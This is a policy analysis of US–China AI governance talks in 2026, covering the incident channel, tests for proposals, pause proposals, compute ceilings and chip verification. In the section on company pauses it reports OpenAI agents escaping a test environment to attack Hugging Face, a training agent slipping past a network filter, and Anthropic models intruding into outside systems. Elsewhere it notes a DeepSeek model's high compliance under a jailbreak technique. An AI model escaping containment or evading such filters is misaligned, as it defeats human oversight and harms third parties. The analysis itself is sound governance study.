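# US–China negotiation on AI: which governance measures are realistic

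## What the two governments have agreed, and how to judge a proposal

Companies in the United States and China build nearly all of the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. In September 2026 the two governments set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of such systems and agreed to create a channel for warning each other of AI incidents. In November President Donald Trump announced that he and President Xi Jinping would also draw up "joint guardrails", which he did not define. Officials, companies and researchers have proposed many measures, such as duties to report very large training runs, tests before a model's release, and limits on what a weapon may do without a human. The two governments have committed themselves to very little so far, and those commitments are a starting point for judging which of these measures are realistic.

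### Models, compute and a shared interest

A modern AI model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Developers train it on enormous amounts of text, code and other data, adjusting the weights to improve its outputs. A frontier model is one at or near the highest level of general capability at the time, so this year's frontier model may be ordinary next year. Much of the difficulty in regulating these models comes from their generality. For example, a model that can help a software owner find flaws in the software can also help an intruder find them.

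Training takes compute, which means both the computing work and the specialised chips that do it. Engineers measure the work in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. The H100, a data-centre chip that the American company Nvidia introduced in 2022, performs roughly 10^15 operations a second at its rated speed. At that speed, a training run of 10^26 FLOP would take ten thousand H100s nearly four months. Anyone who holds a model's weights can copy them quickly and cheaply, but a developer who needs ten thousand chips has to buy, house and power them. That is why so many proposals target compute, usually through a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a legal duty, such as reporting, applies.

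The leading American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, and the leading Chinese ones include DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Zhipu. Several of the Chinese developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify, and which no government can recall afterwards. Because all of these developers are companies, a promise between the two presidents about frontier models mostly commits each government to making its own companies comply.

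The United States and China have a reason to want common rules because some AI dangers could hurt both countries, whichever of them trained the model. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary and the lead American official in the talks, has named two that the dialogue could take up, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*: autonomous AI agents that nobody can control, and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) collects earlier joint statements in which Americans and Chinese acknowledged this kind of concern. At a British summit in 2023, both governments signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned about "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Scientists from the two countries went further in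 2024, at a meeting of the unofficial International Dialogues on AI Safety, and wrote of "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes". Neither statement committed the governments to do anything.

The two governments are also racing each other on AI. Bessent told CNBC that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, as reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. In the same interview, he praised an understanding with Xi. Any workable rule has to accommodate both this rivalry and the willingness to cooperate.

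### From Geneva to Shenzhen

Officials of the two governments first met to discuss AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, after President Joe Biden and Xi had agreed to such talks the previous November. The American delegation raised China's misuse of AI, the Chinese delegation objected to American technology restrictions, and they issued no joint statement. There was no second round before Biden left office. Biden and Xi agreed on the one substantive sentence from that period, about human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, when they met in Lima in November 2024.

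Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Beijing in May 2026. China's foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said on 19 May that the two had agreed to hold a dialogue between governments, according to People's Daily's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Stan (2026), a journalist at The Next Web, reported in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that they discussed shared safety standards but reached no agreement. The two accounts are compatible because Guo announced only an agreement to talk.

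The two governments began talking about AI in September, as part of their trade negotiations. Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng, who lead for their countries on trade, met in New York and Washington from 20 to 23 September. China's commerce ministry then announced that their teams had held a first AI dialogue during the eighth round of economic consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). The White House also wrote of the "next" exchange when it announced the results, so the September dialogue is better counted as the first, although some press reports give that label to the session planned for November.

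Xi's state visit to Washington ran from 23 to 25 September. Late on the last evening, the White House released a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), whose AI passage appears in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The Chinese State Council published its own text the next day, and ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) has both versions. Each creates a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a bilateral channel for incidents. Neither specifies what the parties will discuss or what a developer must do. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) noted at the time that the announcement also left open which incidents would warrant using the channel and what each side would tell the other.

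A commentary by Yuyuan Tantian, a social-media account of China's state broadcaster, shows what Chinese participants hoped to add. It appears in Wallstreetcn's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* (the title means "What the US–China AI dialogue in November will discuss"). A person on the Chinese negotiating side told the account that time had been very short in September and that the two countries planned to press specific issues in November. The commentary proposes three directions:

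- common categories and grades of AI risk, including what counts as a "major risk" or a severe loss of control;
- rules on which incidents to report, how fast, with what information, and what happens to a party that fails to report;
- a place for AI within wider exchanges, with more countries taking part.

Its reason for starting with categories is simple: if the two sides mean different things by "major risk", they have nothing to coordinate.

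Bessent gave the fullest American account of the agenda on 10 November, in prepared remarks to the National Committee on US–China Relations in New York. He expected each side to share its best methods for assessing advanced models before release and for keeping people in charge of the technology, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). His remarks added pre-deployment testing, the evaluation of a model for dangerous capabilities or behaviour before its release or use, to the American description of the talks. But exchanging practices is much weaker than agreeing to test. In the same speech, Bessent warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries.

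Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, beside the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. It was their third meeting of the year and came three days after the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on advanced chips. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that, according to the Chinese readout, the two sides pledged to cooperate more on AI and drug control. The White House had not released a readout shortly after the meeting, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. The most specific result came from Bessent, who told CNBC on 20 November that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI.

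The organisers set the dialogue's next session for 27 November and were preparing it within the trade mechanism, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report in the Taiwanese newspaper UDN. Three days before that date, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article by Gilad Abiri in Caixin, still described the session as due in November. Abiri proposed that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. It is unclear whether the delegations met. Until one of the governments gives an account of the session, the September texts remain the latest written basis for the dialogue.

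The presidents will probably meet for a fourth time in December, at the Group of 20 (G20) summit in Miami. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* mentions the expected meeting but no AI agenda for it. The US–China trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, so discussion of tariffs will leave the presidents less time for AI.

### What is on paper and what officials have only said

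A negotiator can hold the other side to a published text but not to a conversation, which each government can describe as it likes.

| Subject | US written text | Chinese written text | Officials' spoken accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits | "AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits | Bessent: it should prevent misunderstanding between the two systems |
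| Next session | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" | None needed |
| Incident channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" | Bessent: for serious incidents |
| Testing before release | Nothing | Nothing | Bessent: an exchange of best practices |
| Humans in military decisions | Nothing | Only a general line from Xi on keeping AI under human control | Bessent: no major operation without a human |
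| Joint guardrails | Nothing | A pledge of greater AI cooperation | Trump: "some joint guardrails, the two of us" |

The two governments' disagreement over what to call AI is mostly trivial. Trump dislikes the word "artificial" and prefers "super intelligence", and the White House wrote that both leaders had agreed to use his term. China's foreign ministry replied that it "respects the US side's wording", Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports, but the Chinese government kept writing "AI". The wording could cause a small problem in a treaty. Many AI researchers use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far beyond human ability, and a rule about "SI incidents" in that sense would cover nothing that exists. The parallel texts suggest that both governments mean AI in general, but neither text defines its term.

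The gap in the military row is wider. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement released after the talks contains the understanding Bessent described. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) places his version beside the nearest Chinese wording, a Xinhua report that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control". Xi was talking about what the countries should do about AI in general, while Bessent described something they had already agreed about armed forces.

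"Joint guardrails" has the least support, and it is also where Trump's position changed most. Before the September summit, he wrote that AI would be a big topic but that "I want to leave it exactly where it is", and that China's position was the same, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). At the White House, Xi called for AI that stays under human control. The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) interpreted this as some openness to setting boundaries, in contrast to Trump. At the APEC summit in November, Trump said he still opposed "any form of globalist regulation", though he acknowledged that the technology had "some bad elements". But on 19 November, Fox News reported him saying that he and Xi both wanted regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. The next day he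 told reporters at the White House that super intelligence "may be too super", and that he and Xi would therefore do some guardrails together.

Trump's November remarks are consistent with each other if he rejects rules from a global body but accepts rules he makes with one counterpart, and "the two of us" fits that reading. In September he wanted no new guardrails of any kind, so his position seems to have changed. One can only guess why. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) presents the announcement against the background of a series of technology outages in the United States, after which Trump replaced the White House cyber director. His party had also just lost both chambers of Congress in the midterm elections of 3 November. KJZZ found no details on what the guardrails would contain, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply.

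The two governments also differ on who should write the rules. Guo called the bilateral dialogue an "important pathway" but wants the United Nations to have the central role in governing AI. Trump told the APEC summit he would not allow a similar arrangement. For now, only one president has voiced an intention to create guardrails, and negotiators could propose almost anything as their content.

### Where the two countries' own documents overlap

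One way to find topics for US–China dialogue is to look at how each country already approaches AI governance at home. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui et al., 2025) does this systematically, using more than 40 primary documents from the two countries, read in their original languages. They include both government policies and companies' own governance papers. The study codes each document with an adapted version of the scheme behind AGORA, an archive of AI governance documents. The codes record the risks each document identifies, such as poor reliability or users' inability to see how a system works, and the governance approaches it favours, such as setting up new institutions. The study considers a topic promising for dialogue if documents from both countries converge on it.

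Siddiqui and colleagues found strong or moderate overlap on several topics, including risks related to algorithmic transparency and system reliability. Both countries' documents also favour involving many kinds of stakeholder in governance and describe AI as a means of improving safety. They conclude that concrete cooperation is possible despite strategic competition, and they point to earlier periods when rivals kept talking.

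The result is somewhat encouraging for the present talks, but reliability and transparency are far removed from the loss of control and the weapons capabilities on Bessent's list. Agreement that systems should be reliable is also easy to reach, because hardly anyone holds the opposite view and officials can use the same word for quite different duties. To a Chinese regulator, "transparency" may mean filing an algorithm with the state, while to an American company it may mean publishing a report about its own model. The study dates from May 2025, before any of the Trump–Xi meetings on AI. It is most useful for identifying subjects the two delegations could raise without an argument. Its evidence of shared vocabulary doesn't show whether they could agree on an obligation under any of those headings.

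### Five tests for a proposal

What a negotiator needs is a way to tell a measure that could survive contact with both governments from one that only sounds reasonable. Five questions do most of that work:

1. Does each side already do something like it at home?
2. Can each side check the other's compliance without exposing secrets?
3. Does it shift the balance between them?
4. Is it still worth having if the other side cheats?
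5. Can the people now negotiating deliver it?

Domestic precedent comes first because it is the most easily obtained evidence of willingness. A government that already requires its companies to report or test something has an office that handles the reports, and it has already faced the political opposition to the rule. Under an international version, it would have to share or align what it does. Practice should count for more than policy language, for the reason given above about Siddiqui and colleagues' overlaps. A law with an enforcing agency is strong evidence, a voluntary arrangement with companies is weaker, and a sentence in a strategy paper is weaker still.

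The second question concerns verification, or how each party to an agreement checks that the other is keeping it. Arms control inspectors could count missile silos in satellite images, but a frontier model is a file. The most direct way to check what it can do, or how its developer trained it, is to examine what the developer and its government most want to hide: the weights, the training methods, and the location and purpose of data centres. An inspector who learns enough to confirm that a laboratory kept a limit may also learn how to overtake that laboratory. A good measure therefore needs evidence that shows compliance and reveals little else.

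Balance depends on relative position, and a measure worded the same for both countries can affect them unequally. If both accepted the same ceiling on the size of a training run, the country with more chips would give up more, and Bessent puts Chinese chipmakers "probably many years behind". A ban on releasing open weights would fall harder on Chinese companies, which rely on such releases to win users abroad. The two governments do not need to gain exactly the same amount, but a government that expects a measure to leave it further behind or take away its lead will refuse it, even if the measure would make it safer in absolute terms.

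Cheating allows a little arithmetic. Take the absence of any agreement as zero. Let K be what a country gains if both sides keep the agreement, C what it gets if it complies while the other side cheats, and p the probability that the other side complies. The agreement is worth having when

pK + (1 − p)C > 0.

If K is positive and C is zero or better, this holds whenever there is any chance of compliance, and trust hardly matters. Testing one's own models for the ability to help make a biological weapon is plausibly like this, since the tests protect the country that runs them whatever its rival does. If C is negative, the other side must comply with a probability greater than −C/(K − C). With made-up values of 10 for K and −30 for C, the threshold is 75 per cent. A promise to stop training large models could be like this, because a country that keeps it while its rival carries on falls behind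 and gets nothing in return. The answer to the fourth question therefore determines how much the second matters. Weak verification can be enough for a measure that benefits a country even if its rival cheats, but a measure that would be disastrous in that case needs checks good enough to catch cheating early.

Negotiation is often useful even for a measure that is worthwhile whatever the other side does, and that each country could therefore adopt alone. A company that delays a release for testing loses customers to a competitor that does not, and a common requirement reduces that loss. Two governments that use the same definitions can also compare results and understand each other's warnings.

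The last question is whether the negotiators have the authority to carry out a proposal. He Lifeng and Bessent run the dialogue under the trade consultation mechanism. They can arrange exchanges between officials on their own authority, but they do not command either country's armed forces, and Bessent cannot pass a statute. A measure that needs American legislation now has to get through a Congress in which Trump's opponents have won both chambers, and a formal treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the Senate. Guo Shan, an economist at the consultancy Hutong Research, told CNA that the midterms left Trump less able to deliver what he has promised. The practical test for any proposal is whether the official who would have to sign the order takes part in the talks or answers to someone who does.

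## Why neither government will halt alone, and what a joint slowdown would require

The most drastic measure proposed to the two governments is to stop building more capable models, or at least to build them more slowly. Since July 2026, members of Congress, the heads of leading laboratories and more than a thousand laboratory employees have called for some form of halt or slowdown. Their proposals differ, so an argument against one may not apply to another.

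### Four meanings of "pause"

The smallest step is for a company to suspend some of its own training, or hold back a model, and decide for itself when to resume. OpenAI and Anthropic both did this in 2026.

A unilateral halt means that one country stops frontier AI development whatever others do. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would impose one on the United States. The House bill, as described in The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, covers systems whose training took at least 10^25 operations. Ten thousand H100s running at their rated speed would perform that many in about twelve days. Developers could not train, modify or fine-tune such systems, or deploy any they had not yet released, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully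 staffed and had written safety rules. The bill would also ban superintelligence permanently. In their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar add that the United States should seek agreements to prevent superintelligence everywhere, but the US pause would not depend on those agreements.

Representative Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat and one of the bill's original sponsors, wants Democrats to act on it as soon as they take control of Congress. She wrote on X that the top of their agenda "on day 1" should be a pause on advanced AI development, regulation of the industry and a ban on superintelligence. In late November, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, published an essay warning against a "handover" of society to AI. Ansari reposted it and said that action "can't wait until 2027", VOA reports.

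A joint slowdown is a binding agreement between two or more countries to limit the pace of AI development. Many people inside the laboratories want one, or want the means to carry one out later. In July, employees of the leading American laboratories published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", saying that industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time". OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, which reproduces the text. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for slowing automated AI development, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Fortune (2026) counted more than 1,200 signatories, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

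Amodei went further in September. "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," wrote Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He does not mean a halt to training. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out his plan:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators permanent access, much like that of employees.
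2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. The democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, above all China.

Only the third step is a joint slowdown between rivals. Amodei makes the whole plan conditional on China not overtaking the United States and its allies while they slow down.

In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published an open letter calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and the public supports it. More than 50,000 people signed, according to the AI Safety Newsletter. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the most detailed plan for a global ban, proposes a treaty under which the United States and China would stop first and then bring in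 every other country. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), who drafted it, work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction.

### Why neither country will stop first

Both governments answered Amodei's essay within two days, and neither showed any interest in slowing down. Trump called efforts to make his administration slow AI development a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China eclipse the United States, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* also quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". On 22 September he told the UN General Assembly that he wanted no part of international AI regulation. A day later, the chief executives of two leading AI companies told the Security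 Council they were willing to slow down, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. Trump's later talk of "joint guardrails" concerns rules he would make with Xi, so it doesn't weaken his refusal to stop alone.

The Chinese refusal is less direct. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun told reporters on 14 September that "confrontation and vicious competition will only disrupt the process of global AI governance", and that all parties should promote "open and inclusive development" (Xinhua, *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance*, 2026). He never said that China would refuse to slow down. But the essay he was answering also urged Washington to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, and Chinese commentary focused on that. The state-run Global Times called the essay "packed with containment provisions targeting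 China". Beijing was in effect rejecting a slowdown that would keep it in second place, and it has not said how it would respond to one on equal terms.

Each government refuses to halt alone because it worries that its rival will carry on. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. They think even a pause by both countries would last only a couple of years before a developer elsewhere reached the frontier. China has still less reason to stop alone. It is behind, so halting would widen the gap without affecting the world's most capable models.

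A halt also cannot recall open-weight models, and Anthropic's *2028* (2026) warns that anyone who has downloaded one can strip out its safeguards. The Sanders–Casar bill's threshold of 10^25 FLOP leaves another gap, because developers could keep training models the size of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model from early 2025, or OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B during the pause. Scher and colleagues estimate that training these models took about 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP, respectively. The argument from open weights is weaker for the most capable models, because Chinese laboratories seem to have begun withholding the weights of their best ones, as Anthropic also observes.

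Money and military plans both work against a halt. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public and puts the market it could serve at $30 trillion. A long halt would hurt the company, whose value depends on selling ever better models, and its investors. The US government already treats these models as strategic assets. In *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, Goldstein describes reports that Anthropic had placed engineers inside the National Security Agency for offensive cyber operations, and a Commerce Department order in June that cut off all foreign nationals from the company's two newest models. In China, according to Anthropic, the state has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and semiconductors, and the army has bought commercial models, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms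 of unmanned vehicles.

An American halt before January 2029 would require either Trump to change his mind or many Republicans in Congress to vote for it. When Sanders and Casar announced their bill, it was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The Democrats' victory in November only partly removes that obstacle, because Trump can veto a bill and overriding him takes two-thirds of each chamber. The members who want regulation also disagree about how much. The FRONTIER Act, a rival bill with sponsors from both parties, would require independent audits and let the government intervene when a model poses a catastrophic risk, but developers could keep training in the meantime.

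### What a six-month lead buys

The effect of a halt by the leader depends heavily on the follower. In a simple example, the leader is six months ahead and halts for twelve months. Positions are measured in months of progress at normal speed, counted from where the follower stands on the first day, so the leader starts at 6 and stays there during the halt.

| Month of the halt | Leader | Follower at full speed | Follower at half speed | Follower at full speed until level, then half speed |
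|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| 12 | 6 | 12 | 6 | 9 |

If the leader is six months ahead and halts for a year, a follower that continues at full speed catches up after six months and ends the year six months ahead. A follower that relied on learning from the leader, and so slows to half speed, catches up only at the end of the year. In general, a lead of L months shrinks to L − sH after a halt of H months, where s is the follower's speed as a fraction of normal. The leader can halt for L/s months before the follower catches up.

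A follower learns from a leader by reading published research, hiring people who know the methods, and using distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. American security agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" distillation in September, and China's commerce ministry answered that many AI companies use the technique. The simple half-speed case leaves out the fact that a halted leader's existing models stay on the market, so a rival can keep copying them until it has caught up and has nothing left to copy. The last column of the table shows this case, in which the follower still draws level at month six and finishes three months ahead. To slow the follower any earlier, the leader would have to withdraw products it already sells.

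The leading country would also lose its lead by slowing down alone. If it drops to half speed while the follower continues at full speed, it loses half a month of its lead each month, so a six-month lead is gone after a year.

Anthropic said in May 2026 that American systems were probably "at least several months ahead" of Chinese ones, but called such estimates uncertain. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, estimated early in 2026 that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. In October 2025, it estimated that open-weight (downloadable) models of any nationality lagged the best closed models by about three months on average. Six months is therefore a reasonable round number for the example, and someone with access only to open-weight models may not be much further behind. However, the gap has varied, and it could differ from the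 average in the month when a government would have to decide.

These estimates of the gap come mostly from test scores of released models. They leave out unannounced models, and they don't measure how many copies of a model a country can run, which matters for its economy and military. A general score also doesn't show the gap in a particular skill. A country that trails by seven months overall could trail by much more, or much less, at finding flaws in software, which may be the skill its rival fears.

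A lead of a given number of months also represents a larger gap in capability when progress is faster. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the length of task that models can reliably complete has been doubling roughly every four months, up from an older rate of once every seven months. A six-month lead therefore means tasks nearly three times as long, rather than less than twice as long at the older rate.

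Perhaps the most useful evidence is that the gap has stayed about the same for years. This means Chinese laboratories have advanced, on average, as fast as American ones, with fewer and worse chips. Nobody has measured how much of that speed came from copying, and the United States would find out only after halting its own development.

### The best case for stopping anyway

One good reply to these arguments is that a lead has no value in itself, and a country can use it to work on safety. Amodei believes that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities, if researchers used the time well, could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong. He says today's models are an almost endless source of insight into how to build AI well, so researchers would have plenty to study during a halt. But a year or two is longer than the lead. If the follower continues at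 full speed, a country with a six-month lead can halt for only six months before the follower catches up. And Scher and colleagues think that even five years might not be enough to learn how to make a superintelligent system safe.

Chip controls are one way to close that difference. Based on an analysis of the two companies' plans, Anthropic expects Huawei, the main Chinese maker of AI chips, to produce only 4 per cent of Nvidia's total computing power in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. Anthropic says the United States might lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months if Washington tightened its controls and stopped distillation. That is close to the year or two that Amodei wants, which explains why he pairs his call for restraint with a call for restrictions on China. The forecast deserves some caution because Anthropic competes with the Chinese laboratories that the controls would hold back, and because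 a shortage of chips does not translate directly into months of capability. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay in the Cairo Review, points out that DeepSeek built its V3 and R1 models despite the controls.

The controls that would make an American slowdown safe for the United States also make agreement politically harder, because Beijing calls them containment. A Chinese official who sees Washington widen its lead and then propose that everyone slow down has good reason to suspect the offer. Anthropic argues instead that productive talks with China are most likely when the United States has a large advantage. A weaker party may accept worse terms, but it may also refuse to give up its chance of catching up.

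A different reply, which Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman make in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), is that racing may endanger the leader. The race is driven by the belief that superintelligence would give whoever has it a decisive military advantage. If that is true, they argue, a government that sees its rival about to succeed has a strong motive to attack first. A developer in a hurry also has less time to make sure it can control what it is building. And if the race does produce a controllable superintelligence, the few people who command it could overpower their own country's democratic institutions.

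The Cairo Review essay gives examples of how this could go wrong. Uncertainty about who is ahead could prompt cyber or physical attacks on data centres. If Beijing believed that American companies were close to human-level AI, it might take action it would not otherwise consider against Taiwan, where one company makes most of the advanced chips those companies use. These scenarios are speculative and depend on leaders believing that a small lead would be decisive, though nobody has shown that it would be.

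Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a problem of trust. In the payoffs from the test on cheating, K is what a country gains if both sides hold back, and zero is what it gets if both race. Let T be what it gains by racing while the other holds back. If T is larger than K, each country does better by racing whatever the other does, which is a prisoner's dilemma. If K is larger, because even the winner of a race runs a high risk of disaster, each country would prefer to hold back as long as it expected the other to do the same. Which is larger depends mostly on how dangerous the leaders think the technology is, and Trump was in effect claiming that T is larger when he said "whoever wins AI wins."

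The evidence supports a joint slowdown better than a halt by one country, because if the leader stops alone, the follower keeps racing and may be less careful. Anthropic notes that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that a 2025 DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests under a common technique for getting round safeguards, against 8 per cent for American models. Both sources are American and the model is old, so current Chinese practice may be better. Still, a halt can leave both countries worse off if it puts a less careful developer in the lead six months later.

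The United States would still have reason to halt alone in one case, if an American laboratory had strong evidence that its next model would escape human control. Finishing second would then be better than finishing that model, and the government would not need to know anything about China to order a stop. Pachocki came close to saying that the industry is approaching this point. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), he wrote that no laboratory had solved the problem of keeping models aligned and monitored well enough to continue "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". But he was writing about the pace of scaling, and neither he nor his company asked for an American halt.

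### The company pauses of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's own agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The company then paused parts of its frontier development. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that it stopped reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results, for two weeks on the latest models it was preparing for release. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. It paused again in late September, after an agent in training had slipped past a network filter. The Associated Press reported that the company would resume only once it was confident it had additional safeguards. Anthropic had found that its models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that it halted outside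 cyber evaluations and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks.

The August pauses show that frontier training can be interrupted. A company with billions of dollars at stake can suspend an expensive run within days of finding a problem and resume it later.

These events are much weaker evidence of what countries would do. The August stop lasted two weeks, far too short to use up a six-month lead, and on 3 September OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship model. The companies chose which activities to suspend and for how long, and outsiders mostly had to rely on the companies' own accounts. No Chinese developers took part. An airline's decision to ground one type of aircraft after an accident is likewise no evidence that it would stop flying for a year while competitors took its routes.

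Anthropic's change of policy in February is better evidence of how companies behave when a rival is close. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments, used to include a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but version 3.0 dropped it. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic was founded to put safety first, yet its reasoning matches that of the two governments. The employees who signed the July letter also acknowledge that no single laboratory can realistically slow down by itself, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports.

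Critics doubt that the laboratories should be in charge of pacing. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but he objects to an industry policing itself, especially when the company proposing the rules is winning. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) offered principles for legislation and listed steps that Anthropic had taken voluntarily. thezvi replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is still racing towards superintelligence and drawing its competitors along, so its good example has serious drawbacks. The companies also could not arrange a slowdown among themselves. Amodei concedes that some of the coordination he wants is legally difficult without government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rival firms.

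### What a joint slowdown would limit

Anthropic said in June that a meaningful slowdown would require "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in multiple countries" to stop under the same conditions, with each able to verify that the others had stopped. An agreement would also have to specify what the labs must stop doing. Proposals so far concentrate on the size of training runs, the use of chips and the automation of AI research.

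A limit on training compute is the easiest to write down, since more compute has usually meant a more capable model. The draft by Scher and colleagues would prohibit any training run above 10^24 FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and require neither for smaller ones. The ceiling is deliberately low, and DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B both used several times that much compute. Developers could not train even those models again, though people could keep using existing models.

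A ceiling on training is of little use if a government can't tell what its rival's chips are doing, so the draft restricts chips as well. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside a monitored facility. At their rated speed, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP, where training starts to need approval, and about two years to reach the absolute ceiling of 10^24, though both would take longer in practice. Someone with one hidden cluster of that size could therefore train a model that needed approval, but would need years to break the ceiling. The two countries would locate existing chips, track new ones from the factory and have inspectors check whether each facility was training new models or running old ones.

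The draft's most contentious provision bans research that would make general AI models more capable or defeat the monitoring. Even its supporters say such a restriction is normally a bad idea. The draft includes it because better methods have, according to Scher and colleagues, cut the compute needed for a given level of capability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a permitted training run of 10^24 FLOP would in two years match what 9 × 10^24 FLOP achieves today, well beyond DeepSeek-R1. A single discovery can have a similar effect at once. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary compute by a factor of about seven. Supporters think the ban is enforceable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, and governments could interview them and protect whistleblowers.

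Automated research makes the problem more urgent. If AI systems take over designing and training their successors, methods could improve much faster, and inspectors would no longer learn much from counting human researchers. The evidence is unsettled. The Institute for Progress, an American policy think tank, reviewed it after the July letter. OpenAI and Anthropic leaders expect full automation of AI research by 2028. METR, which measures AI capabilities, has a simple model in which AI does more than 99 per cent of AI research tasks by 2032. As of August, Epoch AI's measurements showed no recent acceleration in general capabilities.

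Because of this uncertainty, IFP wants rules that apply only if the danger appears. Experts would identify which kinds of automated research were likely to pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. If a company crossed one, the government would give it incentives to move chips and staff into making research safer, or into spreading existing AI through the economy. Under IFP's version of pacing, capabilities might still improve much faster than they do now. IFP also requires that its policies not systematically disadvantage more cautious companies and countries, which a unilateral halt would do.

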